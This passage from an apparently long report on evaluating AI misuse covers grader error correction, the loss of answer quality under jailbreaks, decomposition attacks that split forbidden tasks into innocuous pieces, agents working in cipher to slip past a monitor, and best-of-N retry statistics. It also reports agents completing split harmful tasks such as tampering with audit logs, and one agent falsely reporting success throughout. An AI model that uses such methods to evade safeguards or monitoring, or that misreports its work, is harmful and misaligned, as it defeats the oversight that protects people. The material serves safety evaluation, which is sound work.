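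The weak baseline needs the same care. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 34% on Brown and colleagues' biology questions, far below the smaller Qwen3-235B, partly because it refused to answer some of them. Attackers can remove those refusals, so a tester who doesn't remove them will overstate how much the closed model adds.

### Answers that comply but don't help

A request for a plan or a procedure needs a grader because, unlike a multiple-choice question, it has no answer key. Early graders mostly checked whether the model had refused. A 2023 paper reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and showed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing an attacker could act on.

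StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that looks for specific, convincing content. To check the grader, five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses on a scale later converted to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 higher than the labellers' on average, while the StrongREJECT grader's scores were 0.01 higher. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search for refusal phrases also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

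The grader was less accurate on the responses that matter most, those that people had rated at least partly harmful. Its average error was 0.20 on these responses and 0.08 over all responses. The overall error was lower because many responses were worthless and easy to score as zero.

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that overcame more refusals tended to produce worse answers. Part of their evidence comes from tests on Dolphin, an open-weight model already trained not to refuse, so a jailbreak could change only the quality of its answers. In an early version of the work, some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 78% to 35%, even after the researchers excluded replies that didn't pick a valid option.

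By design, StrongREJECT does not meet the condition that weak models should fail. It uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that people can check the answers and researchers can publish them without much risk. It is a good test of whether a jailbreak produces a real answer, but a high score doesn't mean an attacker has gained anything.

### FAR.AI's requests and graders

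*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI scores the attacks behind its rankings. FAR.AI uses 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half the requests, called DeepHarm, are technical and would be dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking. The other half, called Propensity, are less technical and make the harmful intent obvious.

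A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the candidate requests for DeepHarm. Two outside experts then rated each selected request for whether it made scientific sense and whether it had an innocent use. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with ordinary industrial ones. No subject experts rated the Propensity requests.

To check that models refuse these requests, Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never complied. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 DeepHarm requests and with none of the others.

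Three automated graders, all based on GPT-5.4-mini, then score each response from 0 to 1. The first rates how fully the response complies, and the second rates how relevant it is to the request. The third measures how much the response covers of a list of expected harmful content. A response counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for content.

The lists of expected content come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own answers, so a response that uses a better method than DeepSeek's might match the list poorly and fail. The test also gives little evidence of misuse uplift, because an open-weight model could produce an answer to every request. It does measure how well safeguards hold, which is what a security ranking needs.

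Five members of FAR.AI's red team, none of them subject experts, checked the graders by labelling 600 responses. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people judged unsuccessful, and missed 23.6% of those that people judged successful. These rates probably understate the graders' errors slightly, because the team re-examined only the 84 responses on which the graders and the original labels disagreed, so any change to a label could only increase agreement. Before this review the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

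### Correcting for grader errors

Testers can correct a measured success rate for known grader errors. The graders flag most of the true successes and a few of the failures, so

flagged rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

which rearranges to

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

If the graders flag 20% of responses, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or about 24%.

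This correction should take the subject into account, since the graders' error rates differ a lot between subjects. They missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, and in chemistry they wrongly flagged 7.6% of failures as successes. If the graders flag 20% of attacks as successes, the corrected rate is therefore 30% in biology, 23% in cybersecurity and 17% in chemistry. These figures are themselves uncertain. The biology sample contained only 20 failed attacks, and the graders wrongly flagged none of them, but with so few the true false-positive rate could be as high as 16%.

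The correction is even less certain for models with strong safeguards. The sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the review none of the 200 counted as a real jailbreak, so the graders' miss rate could not be measured for either model. The graders wrongly flagged two of GPT-5.5's responses, so a success rate of 1% or 2% on such a model may consist entirely of grader errors.

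How Timm and colleagues drew the sample also matters. They chose the 400 responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that the graders had flagged about half of them. In the final counts, 188 of the 194 flagged responses were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. If the same proportions held in a run where the graders flagged only 200 of 1,000 responses, about 194 of the flagged responses and 225 of the 800 unflagged ones would be real successes, so the true success rate would be 42% rather than 24%.

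The more accurate figure depends on how often the graders flagged responses in the full set from which the sample came. The published miss rate is right for that set if they flagged about half the responses, and too low if they flagged fewer. For a model that blocks almost everything, most unflagged responses are plain refusals, so 42% would be far too high. To find the right figure, a tester needs people to label a random sample of unflagged responses from the model and attack being tested.

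When graders miss successes, it is also harder for a jailbreak to reach FAR.AI's 75% cut-off for counting as universal. If the graders miss a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, and would reach 75% less than one time in ten. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four newest models it tested. That result may well be correct, because filters blocked most plain biology requests before the model began to answer, and an expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But grading errors could also have hidden some. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks and argue that this doesn't change the ranking of models, which is reasonable for a ranking but weaker support for a claim that an area is secure.

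### Specific answers can still be wrong

None of these graders shows that an answer is correct. A bread recipe can name a type of flour and give exact quantities and an oven temperature, but fail because one number is wrong. It would still score well for compliance, relevance and specificity.

FAR.AI's human labels have the same limit. For technical requests, the labellers judged whether a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked it. Timm and colleagues say they don't assess accuracy or uplift. Using a stronger model as the grader only partly solves the problem because, as Nikolić and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether that model knows enough to judge.

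Multiple-choice questions test accuracy, but recognising the right option is easier than producing it, and a real attacker has no list of options. In cybersecurity, testers can often run the model's code in an isolated copy of the target system and see whether it works. This is probably the best scoring method for any kind of forbidden task, because it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion or a list of expected content.

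Answers in biology and chemistry can't be checked as easily. Expert reviewers can find wrong steps, and also missing steps that a novice wouldn't notice. They are most useful when they compare answers from the jailbroken and helpful-only models without knowing which is which, because this measures the loss of quality on the real task. But reviewers can disagree, as FAR.AI's did about chemistry, and some errors only show up when someone tries the procedure.

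Laboratory work can reveal those errors. Testers can ask volunteers to carry out a harmless procedure that needs similar skills, with one group using the closed model and another using only the weak baseline. This measures what people can do in practice, including the manual skill that they can't get from text. Testers still have to assume that success with the harmless procedure carries over to the dangerous one. They also need many volunteers, because with 20 in each group and success rates around 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points.

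## Measuring how much answer quality survives a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it would if it had never refused. If this loss were large and reliable, a developer could count it as an extra safeguard when judging how dangerous a release is. The two main experiments found very different losses. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, found that some jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by more than 90%. A year later, Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that the strongest model they tested lost 7.7% on average.

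### Jailbreaking models that refuse maths

Nikolić and colleagues used four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They made the models refuse harmless biology or maths questions, then tried eight attacks of five kinds:

- instructing the model to answer after all
- retraining it to answer
- filling the prompt with examples of answered questions
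- searching automatically for text that triggers a compliant reply (two attacks)
- getting another model to translate or rewrite the request (three attacks)

The first two attacks are mainly controls. If the added refusals had damaged the models' skills, no attack could have restored the original accuracy. But the 70B model lost no accuracy on biology or school maths when instructed to answer, and very little when retrained. The losses under other attacks therefore came from the attacks themselves.

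Those losses varied widely. Filling the prompt with examples barely reduced accuracy, but it got past refusals on the biology questions less than 20% of the time. One of the rewriting attacks cut the 70B model's accuracy on school maths by 91%, from its normal 93.9% to about 8% of jailbroken answers. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Attacks that got past refusals about equally often could have very different taxes, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

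Many of the wrong answers looked fine. In one case the jailbroken model showed all its working but misapplied some pay rises halfway through and got 7 kilograms instead of 20.

The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest to a real attack on a closed model, because it relied on the model's own safety training. Two rewriting attacks got answers to more than 99% of the maths problems that had been reworded to sound harmful. Across all the attacks on this model, accuracy fell by at most 26%.

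Nikolić and colleagues also found that the jailbreak tax was not lower for larger Llama models or higher for harder maths problems. Under one rewriting attack, the 70B model lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems and an even larger share on school maths.

The biology and maths results aren't directly comparable. The biology questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, which limits how large the tax can be. For the 70B model, which normally scored 79.2%, the limit is about 68%. The maths questions had no such limit.

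### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks. Most came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and testers at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen disguise text with a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play or misleading instructions.

The researchers tested five Claude models on multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, two LAB-Bench tasks about laboratory protocols and DNA cloning, and a virology test. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the one that scored best for each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak. No single way was best in more than about 20% of combinations, so an attacker who always used the same one would usually get worse results.

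These are averages over the five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy under a jailbreak | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

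(The last column averages the relative losses on the separate benchmarks, so it differs slightly from what the other two columns would give.)

Even under an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks the strongest model therefore gets roughly the full ability of a somewhat older model.

Much of the improvement seems to come from models getting better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found that models did much better on the questions when they had decoded the text successfully (a correlation of 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The other kinds of jailbreak reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy a lot, but from Sonnet 4 onwards the loss was mostly less than 10%. Under the strongest attack tested, the models that Anthropic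 protects with classifiers lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and the classifiers rarely blocked the attack.

### Where the losses remain

The 7.7% average for the strongest model comes mostly from one benchmark. On the DNA cloning questions, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about 25%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost an average of 3.5%. The cloning result is less certain because that set seems to contain only 33 questions (every score without a jailbreak is a multiple of 1/33).

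Zhu and colleagues think that jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps a lot, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helps. They suggest that handling the jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate across steps. They didn't test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

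Input length could also explain some of it. Jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses. A typical jailbreak added about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a cloning question, at least seven times as many as on any other benchmark.

On the cloning questions, turning on maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's jailbreak tax from 17% to 25%, but its average jailbroken accuracy also rose, from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax increased only because accuracy without a jailbreak improved even more.

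Scores fell most in a preliminary test of agentic work, in which the model carries out a long task by itself, using tools and delegating parts to other agents. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets.

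The losses behind that average range from 1.7% to 75.6%, and an attacker would look for a jailbreak near the low end. The researchers wanted the agent to work in cipher so that a monitor wouldn't notice what it was doing. But depending on the cipher, about a quarter to three quarters of its turns slipped into plain text, which a real monitor might have blocked. The 40% average loss could be too high, because the researchers made only a first attempt at adapting the jailbreaks, or too low, because an agent that stayed fully disguised might do worse.

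An earlier paper, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found little loss in agentic work after using one simple jailbreak on agents with harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The agents in the earlier experiment only had to stop refusing, whereas Zhu and colleagues tried to make theirs hide the whole job from a monitor. The disguise may explain the large losses, although some of the jailbreaks without a cipher also caused large losses. If the disguise is responsible, the tax on agentic work is partly an effect of good monitoring, and a developer that weakened its monitoring would also reduce the tax.

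### Why the two experiments disagree

The two studies may disagree about the effect of model capability partly because they tested different ranges of models. The largest Llama model in the earlier study scored 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions before anyone made it refuse, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier study's range seems to end about where the later one's begins. The tax could stay high until roughly that level and fall above it, in which case both studies would be right about the models they tested.

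The two studies also used different attacks. The highest taxes in the 2025 study came from attacks in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rewrote the request. Rewriting can remove information that the answer depends on, and Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the model to leave the question itself unchanged. The later study left out attacks of this kind, since none of its 28 jailbreaks needs another model to construct it. Many of them are of a kind that stronger models handle well, such as ciphers. A cipher makes a question harder to read but leaves its content intact, so a model that can decode it loses little.

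The measured loss of accuracy can depend heavily on the attack, even for a single model and benchmark. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%. The first attack left the model only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. They took the difference between the attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find new ones that reduce accuracy less.

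Keeping the best of ten ways of asking also makes the later study's attacker more skilled. For the strongest models, the approach that most often worked best was a two-step one that has the model decode the question before answering it. But the selection also raises the score without a jailbreak, for example from 42.9% to 64.6% for Haiku 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. So it is hard to say how much the selection lowered the tax, though it clearly makes both scores more realistic.

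In the later study's two-step approaches, the model received the answer options in plain text even when a cipher disguised the question, which probably makes the measured tax too low. A model that had decoded only part of the question could use the options to work out the rest. Someone with a real forbidden question has no answer options to give the model, and would have to disguise them if they did.

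The findings about task difficulty are easier to reconcile. Nikolić and colleagues compared easy maths with hard maths, both of which need reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues compared questions that mostly need recall with questions that need reasoning. A jailbreak could disrupt reasoning in general without doing more damage to the hardest problems.

### Combining passage and quality

To estimate what an attacker recovers, a tester also needs to know how often the jailbreak gets through. Zhu and colleagues measured this against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, which blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks almost every time. The closest competitor to the strongest attack went unblocked on 84% of forbidden requests to two of the three protected models, and it reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Multiplying the two gives

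0.84 × 0.90 = 76% and 0.84 × 0.86 = 72%

so the attack seems to recover roughly three quarters of the refused capability. However, the two figures come from different sets of questions, so the usual caution about multiplying separate measurements applies.

The blocked requests might not be typical, but this matters less than usual here because both figures are high. Suppose that, of the tasks the model could do if nothing stopped it, the classifiers block 16% and the jailbreak would spoil the answers to 14%. If no task is in both groups, the attacker gets 70%. If all the spoiled tasks are also blocked, the attacker gets 84%. The true figure must lie between these, and the product (84% × 86%, or about 72%) is near the bottom of the range.

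A bigger problem is that there were only 25 forbidden prompts. The 84% figure means 21 went unblocked, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%. This alone widens the estimate to between 56% and 84%.

It is also uncertain whether the quality loss carries over to dangerous tasks. If the attacker wanted help with long agentic work and the loss there were 40%, the product would be only 50%.

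Finally, the 84% counts every conversation that the classifier let through, which could include some in which the model itself refused or wrote something useless. If so, the estimate is too high.

Three quarters is therefore a reasonable first guess for short questions, but probably too high for long tasks. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *AgentHarm* are easier to combine because the refusal rate and quality score come from the same tasks. The model refused 16% of the harmful tasks and scored 81.9% on the rest, so its overall score was about 69% if refusals count as zero. That is 84% of its score on the harmless versions of the tasks.

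### Whether a safety case can rely on the tax

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) made such an argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its evidence included the claim that jailbreaks can make a model's answers substantially worse even when they succeed.

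Some of the evidence for this came from a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders gave points for details that often appear in a helpful-only model's answers. The average scores, summed over the eight questions, were 38.7 points for jailbroken answers that passed and 56 for helpful-only answers, so the jailbroken answers scored 31% lower.

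This figure has an advantage over the benchmark results because the questions were actually harmful. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on once they reached the passing score. On seven of the eight questions, the average jailbroken score was within one point of the passing score. The 31% therefore reflects where Anthropic set the passing score more than how good the answers could have been. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on average than the helpful-only ones.

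A year later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the tax in safety cases, and not to assume in risk assessments that a jailbreak reduces uplift unless someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. Their advice goes against an argument that Anthropic, their employer, had used.

Their evidence has limits. They tested models from only one company, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. They used harmless questions and assumed the losses would be similar on harmful ones. Their only agentic test found large losses.

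Because of most of these limits, the real tax could be higher than Zhu and colleagues measured, but that doesn't give a developer a reason to rely on it. A developer who relies on the tax has to show that every attack likely to get through also makes the answers much worse. A single attack that gets through and barely lowers answer quality would disprove this, and Zhu and colleagues found one for science questions. Their advice is therefore sound for question answering, at least on the models they tested.

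For agentic work, the advice to assume no loss is a precaution. It could greatly overstate what an attacker can do, and a developer might then block more legitimate work than necessary. But assuming a 40% loss would be risky when a jailbreak in the same test caused a loss of only 1.7%. A developer could reasonably start by assuming no loss, then lower its risk estimate only for attacks and tasks where it has measured one.

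As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication on another company's models or on newer Claude models. Opus 4.6 is no longer close to the frontier. If the trend has continued, current models lose even less on short questions, but there is no trend yet for long agentic tasks.

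## Measuring decomposition and repeated attempts

To test a jailbreak, a tester sends forbidden requests and grades the answers. This method doesn't work for a decomposition attack, because the attacker never sends the forbidden request. A tester who graded each answer separately would see ordinary answers to ordinary questions and record no failure.

The tester has to treat the whole task as one trial. The simulated attacker gets a forbidden task and a limited number of queries, and the grader scores only the finished result. Every query counts towards the limit, including any that the model refused or that turned out to be useless.

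*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decomposition on coding agents. It divides work that would create a security flaw into three routine-looking tickets, then runs an exploit against the combined code. The agents produced vulnerable code in 0% to 20.4% of cases when asked for the flaw directly, and in 53% to 86% when given the same work in stages.

Results for safeguards also need converting from single queries to whole tasks, because a per-query rate can make a classifier look weaker than it is. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which splits 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into 1,522 subtasks. Three safety classifiers each flagged about 3% of the subtasks. But a task has six subtasks on average, so if the flags fell at random, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one flagged subtask.

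### What the closed model contributes

In the decomposition attack that Brown and colleagues tested, a weak model without safeguards splits the question, the closed model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. If the final answer is right, the closed model may have made the difference, or the weak model may have managed without it. To tell these apart, a tester needs three scores on the same tasks:

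- the weak model alone
- the weak model with the closed model's partial answers
- the capability ceiling, from a helpful-only version of the closed model that gets the whole task

The second score minus the first is the misuse uplift. The third score minus the second is the capability the attack failed to recover.

The weak model should follow the same procedure when it works alone, because splitting a question into parts might help even if no better model answers them. Brown and colleagues checked this by having the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer its own sub-questions. It got 28% to 33% of the four-option questions right, slightly better than guessing.

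Decomposition did worse than asking the closed model directly on WMDP questions, which it was willing to answer. This loss resembles the jailbreak tax, but here a weak model writes the final answer from fragments alone.

A low score under decomposition can therefore mean that the closed model refused the sub-questions, that the sub-questions were the wrong ones, or that the weak model couldn't combine the answers. Testers can find out which by improving one step at a time. When Brown and colleagues trained the weak model to split questions better, using only harmless examples, the score against GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 50.6%. An attacker who knows the subject might do better than the weak model, so a test that relies on one for these steps probably underestimates how much skilled people can recover.

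### Twelve calls per question

Brown and colleagues gave each attack twelve calls to the closed model for each of their 50 dangerous biology questions. The table shows the best of four jailbreaks and the improved version of the decomposition attack.

| Closed model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
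| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The newest of these models came out in 2025, so the scores don't describe current safeguards, but the pattern is still informative. A successful jailbreak gets the closed model to work on the whole question, which helps the attacker more than having a weak model assemble fragments. Jailbreaks therefore did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less. GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks, and decomposition recovered much more from it than they did.

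Brown and colleagues say decomposition is most effective against the safest models. This is true of GPT-5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as badly as GPT-5 when asked directly, and one of the jailbreaks worked on it as well as decomposition did. The important factor seems to be how well a model resists jailbreaks, and its refusals of plain requests don't measure that.

The sub-questions didn't all look harmless either. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. If a question required six answers, and the attacker had an independent 48.3% chance of getting each one, the attacker would get all six about 1% of the time. The attack still worked fairly often, so the weak model could evidently succeed without some of the answers. This is easier for a multiple-choice question than for a procedure in which every step matters.

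The rise in GPT-5's score from 1.3% to 50.6% also overstates the attacker's gain. The weak model scored about 30% when it went through the same steps alone, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 points, or 27 after correcting for guessing.

The comparison with jailbreaks is also uneven, because a refused jailbreak scores zero while a decomposition attack always ends with the weak model choosing an option. Suppose the jailbroken GPT-5 was right on three quarters of the questions it answered. It would then have answered about a quarter of all the questions, and an attacker who guessed the rest would have scored about 37% instead of 18.7%. Decomposition would still be ahead, but by about 13 points instead of 32. Testers should let every attack use the weak model's answer when the closed model refuses.

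A better open-weight model can gain nothing from a closed model's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% alone and did no better with GPT-5's answers, though it gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5 and 88% with Gemini. These attacks used six sub-questions and no special training, so they could probably be stronger. Anyone who had Qwen3-235B could already beat the 50.6% that the small model reached with GPT-5's help.

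### Agents that complete the parts

DecompBench tests agents that act in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. The tasks include tampering with audit logs and altering invoices. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's conversation history after every subtask, as if each subtask came from a different account. The agent could therefore build on earlier work only through files and other changes it had left behind. An attack succeeded only if the finished work passed every check, and most checks inspected the system directly.

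| Agent | Refused, whole task | Completed, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, split task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
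| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

(A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.)

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026, completed fewer split tasks than their smaller relatives. Kothamasu and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and attribute the gap to overthinking, but extra refusals also explain part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5 mini's, and extra refusals account for about 11 of those points. Claude Opus 5's rate was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, with refusals accounting for about 8. The stronger models' safeguards helped somewhat, but most failures on split tasks were mistakes in carrying out the work.

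The benchmark is better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. Its weak baseline, a small Llama model with its refusals removed, completed none of the tasks, but it received only whole tasks. The other agents also received tasks that GPT-4o, itself a closed model, had already split. A fair baseline would give the weak model the same subtasks. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is also a problem for any claim of uplift because it completed more split tasks than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

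*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the weak model splits up the task. On a difficult set of cybersecurity exercises, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved 0% alone and 36.7% to 40.0% when it supervised GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the full objective. This is good evidence that a weak model can direct a stronger one. It doesn't show how much refused capability the attack recovered, because the researchers treated these exercises as forbidden only for the test.

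### More answers, but little help with fraud

An attack can raise compliance without giving the attacker much useful help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, studied this with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The researchers sent 14 models fixed sequences of twelve prompts, covering each crime from planning to scaling up. One version of each sequence stated the criminal purpose, and the other gave an innocent reason for the same questions.

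An AI grader scored each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures how ready the material is to use. A score of 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, and 4 is something a criminal could use immediately. "Information access" measures how far the response goes beyond a basic web search.

The innocent version raised the average score for information access by 1.20 points. It raised the average for actionability by 0.86 points, from about 1.4 to 2.3, so the typical response changed from a refusal to generic information. Across all the tests, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 for actionability.

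The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, adds that the few responses that were more useful came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. With innocent prompts, a small, free Llama model without refusals would have helped a fraudster more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a predicted actionability score of 3.26 against 1.45.

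Mai and colleagues call the innocent version a decomposition attack, but both versions split the crime into the same stages. The comparison therefore measures the effect of hiding the purpose, not how much splitting helps. The grader also scored responses individually, so the results don't show whether twelve generic answers add up to a workable fraud. The prompts were fixed, so the simulated criminal couldn't follow up on a promising reply. Mai and colleagues describe the attacks as low-effort. Their results are reassuring about people who try something simple, but a skilled attacker might get considerably more help.

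### The mathematics of trying again

An attacker can also just repeat a request. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, 100 tries give an 87% chance.

Even when every single try looks safe, repetition can succeed. None of Nguyen and colleagues' unmodified requests to Llama 2 succeeded on a single try, although the stricter grader passed half of them within 100. (One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at about 42%.)

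It is tempting to measure the average success rate over all tasks and put it into the formula. This gives too high an answer when some tasks are easier to unlock than others. In each column below, the average chance per try is 2%:

| Tries per task | Every task at 2% | Half at 4%, half at zero | A tenth at 20%, the rest at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% |
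| 100 | 87% | 49% | 10% |

Extra tries are wasted on tasks that never succeed and on tasks that have already succeeded. For a given average success rate, the total is always highest when every task has the same chance of success. The first two columns are almost the same at ten tries but very different at 100, so a test with few tries may not show which one describes the model.

The success rate of real attacks can vary widely between requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts.

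Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by assuming that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to a small number of tries, n, and use it to predict the result for a larger number, N:

success within N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n tries) × (n/N)^α

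The fitted number α is lower when more of the requests have a very small chance of success. If an attack succeeds on 50% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 80% within 1,000 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, the prediction would be 99.9%.

In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

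The beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* had to add a separate group for requests with no chance of success, which a beta distribution can't represent. Testers can't be sure that a request belongs in that group. After 100 failures in a row, the true chance of success per try could still be as high as 3%, which would make success almost certain within 1,000 tries. Where possible, testers should run as many tries as they care about rather than predict the results from fewer, and publish the number of successes for each task.

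The formula also works only if the tries are independent. A classifier that blocks a particular input will probably block the same input every time, so sending it again doesn't help. So a tester who measures the chance of success on the model without its classifiers can't use the formula to predict attacks on the full service.

### Attackers who can't recognise the right answer

Like union coverage, the formula counts a success if any answer is right, even if the attacker can't tell which one.

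Suppose that 8% of tries get past the safeguards and a quarter of the resulting answers are correct, so that p is again 2%. After 100 tries, the attacker has about eight answers, of which about two are right. An attacker who can test them all, as with computer code, succeeds 87% of the time, while one who has to pick an answer at random succeeds about 25% of the time. Choosing the most common answer would help if the wrong answers all differed, but not if the model kept making the same mistake.

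This problem is obvious in multiple-choice tests, where a person who guesses at random twelve times on a four-option question will pick the right option at least once 97% of the time. If Brown and colleagues had counted any correct answer among twelve calls, their results would have been almost meaningless.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker may also be unable to check the partial answers, so a single wrong answer can spoil everything that follows. One DecompBench agent completed the first few subtasks, then misread a reply and passed on the wrong value. The later steps achieved nothing, although the agent reported success throughout. An attacker who can check each step can repeat only the one that failed, which takes much less work than starting again. Evaluators should therefore report whether their test lets the attacker check and repeat individual steps.

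### Monitoring across an account

Both routes leave a trail of queries, which may lead the provider to ban the account before the attacker finishes.

Suppose each failed try has a chance d of getting the account banned. With no limit on tries, the chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

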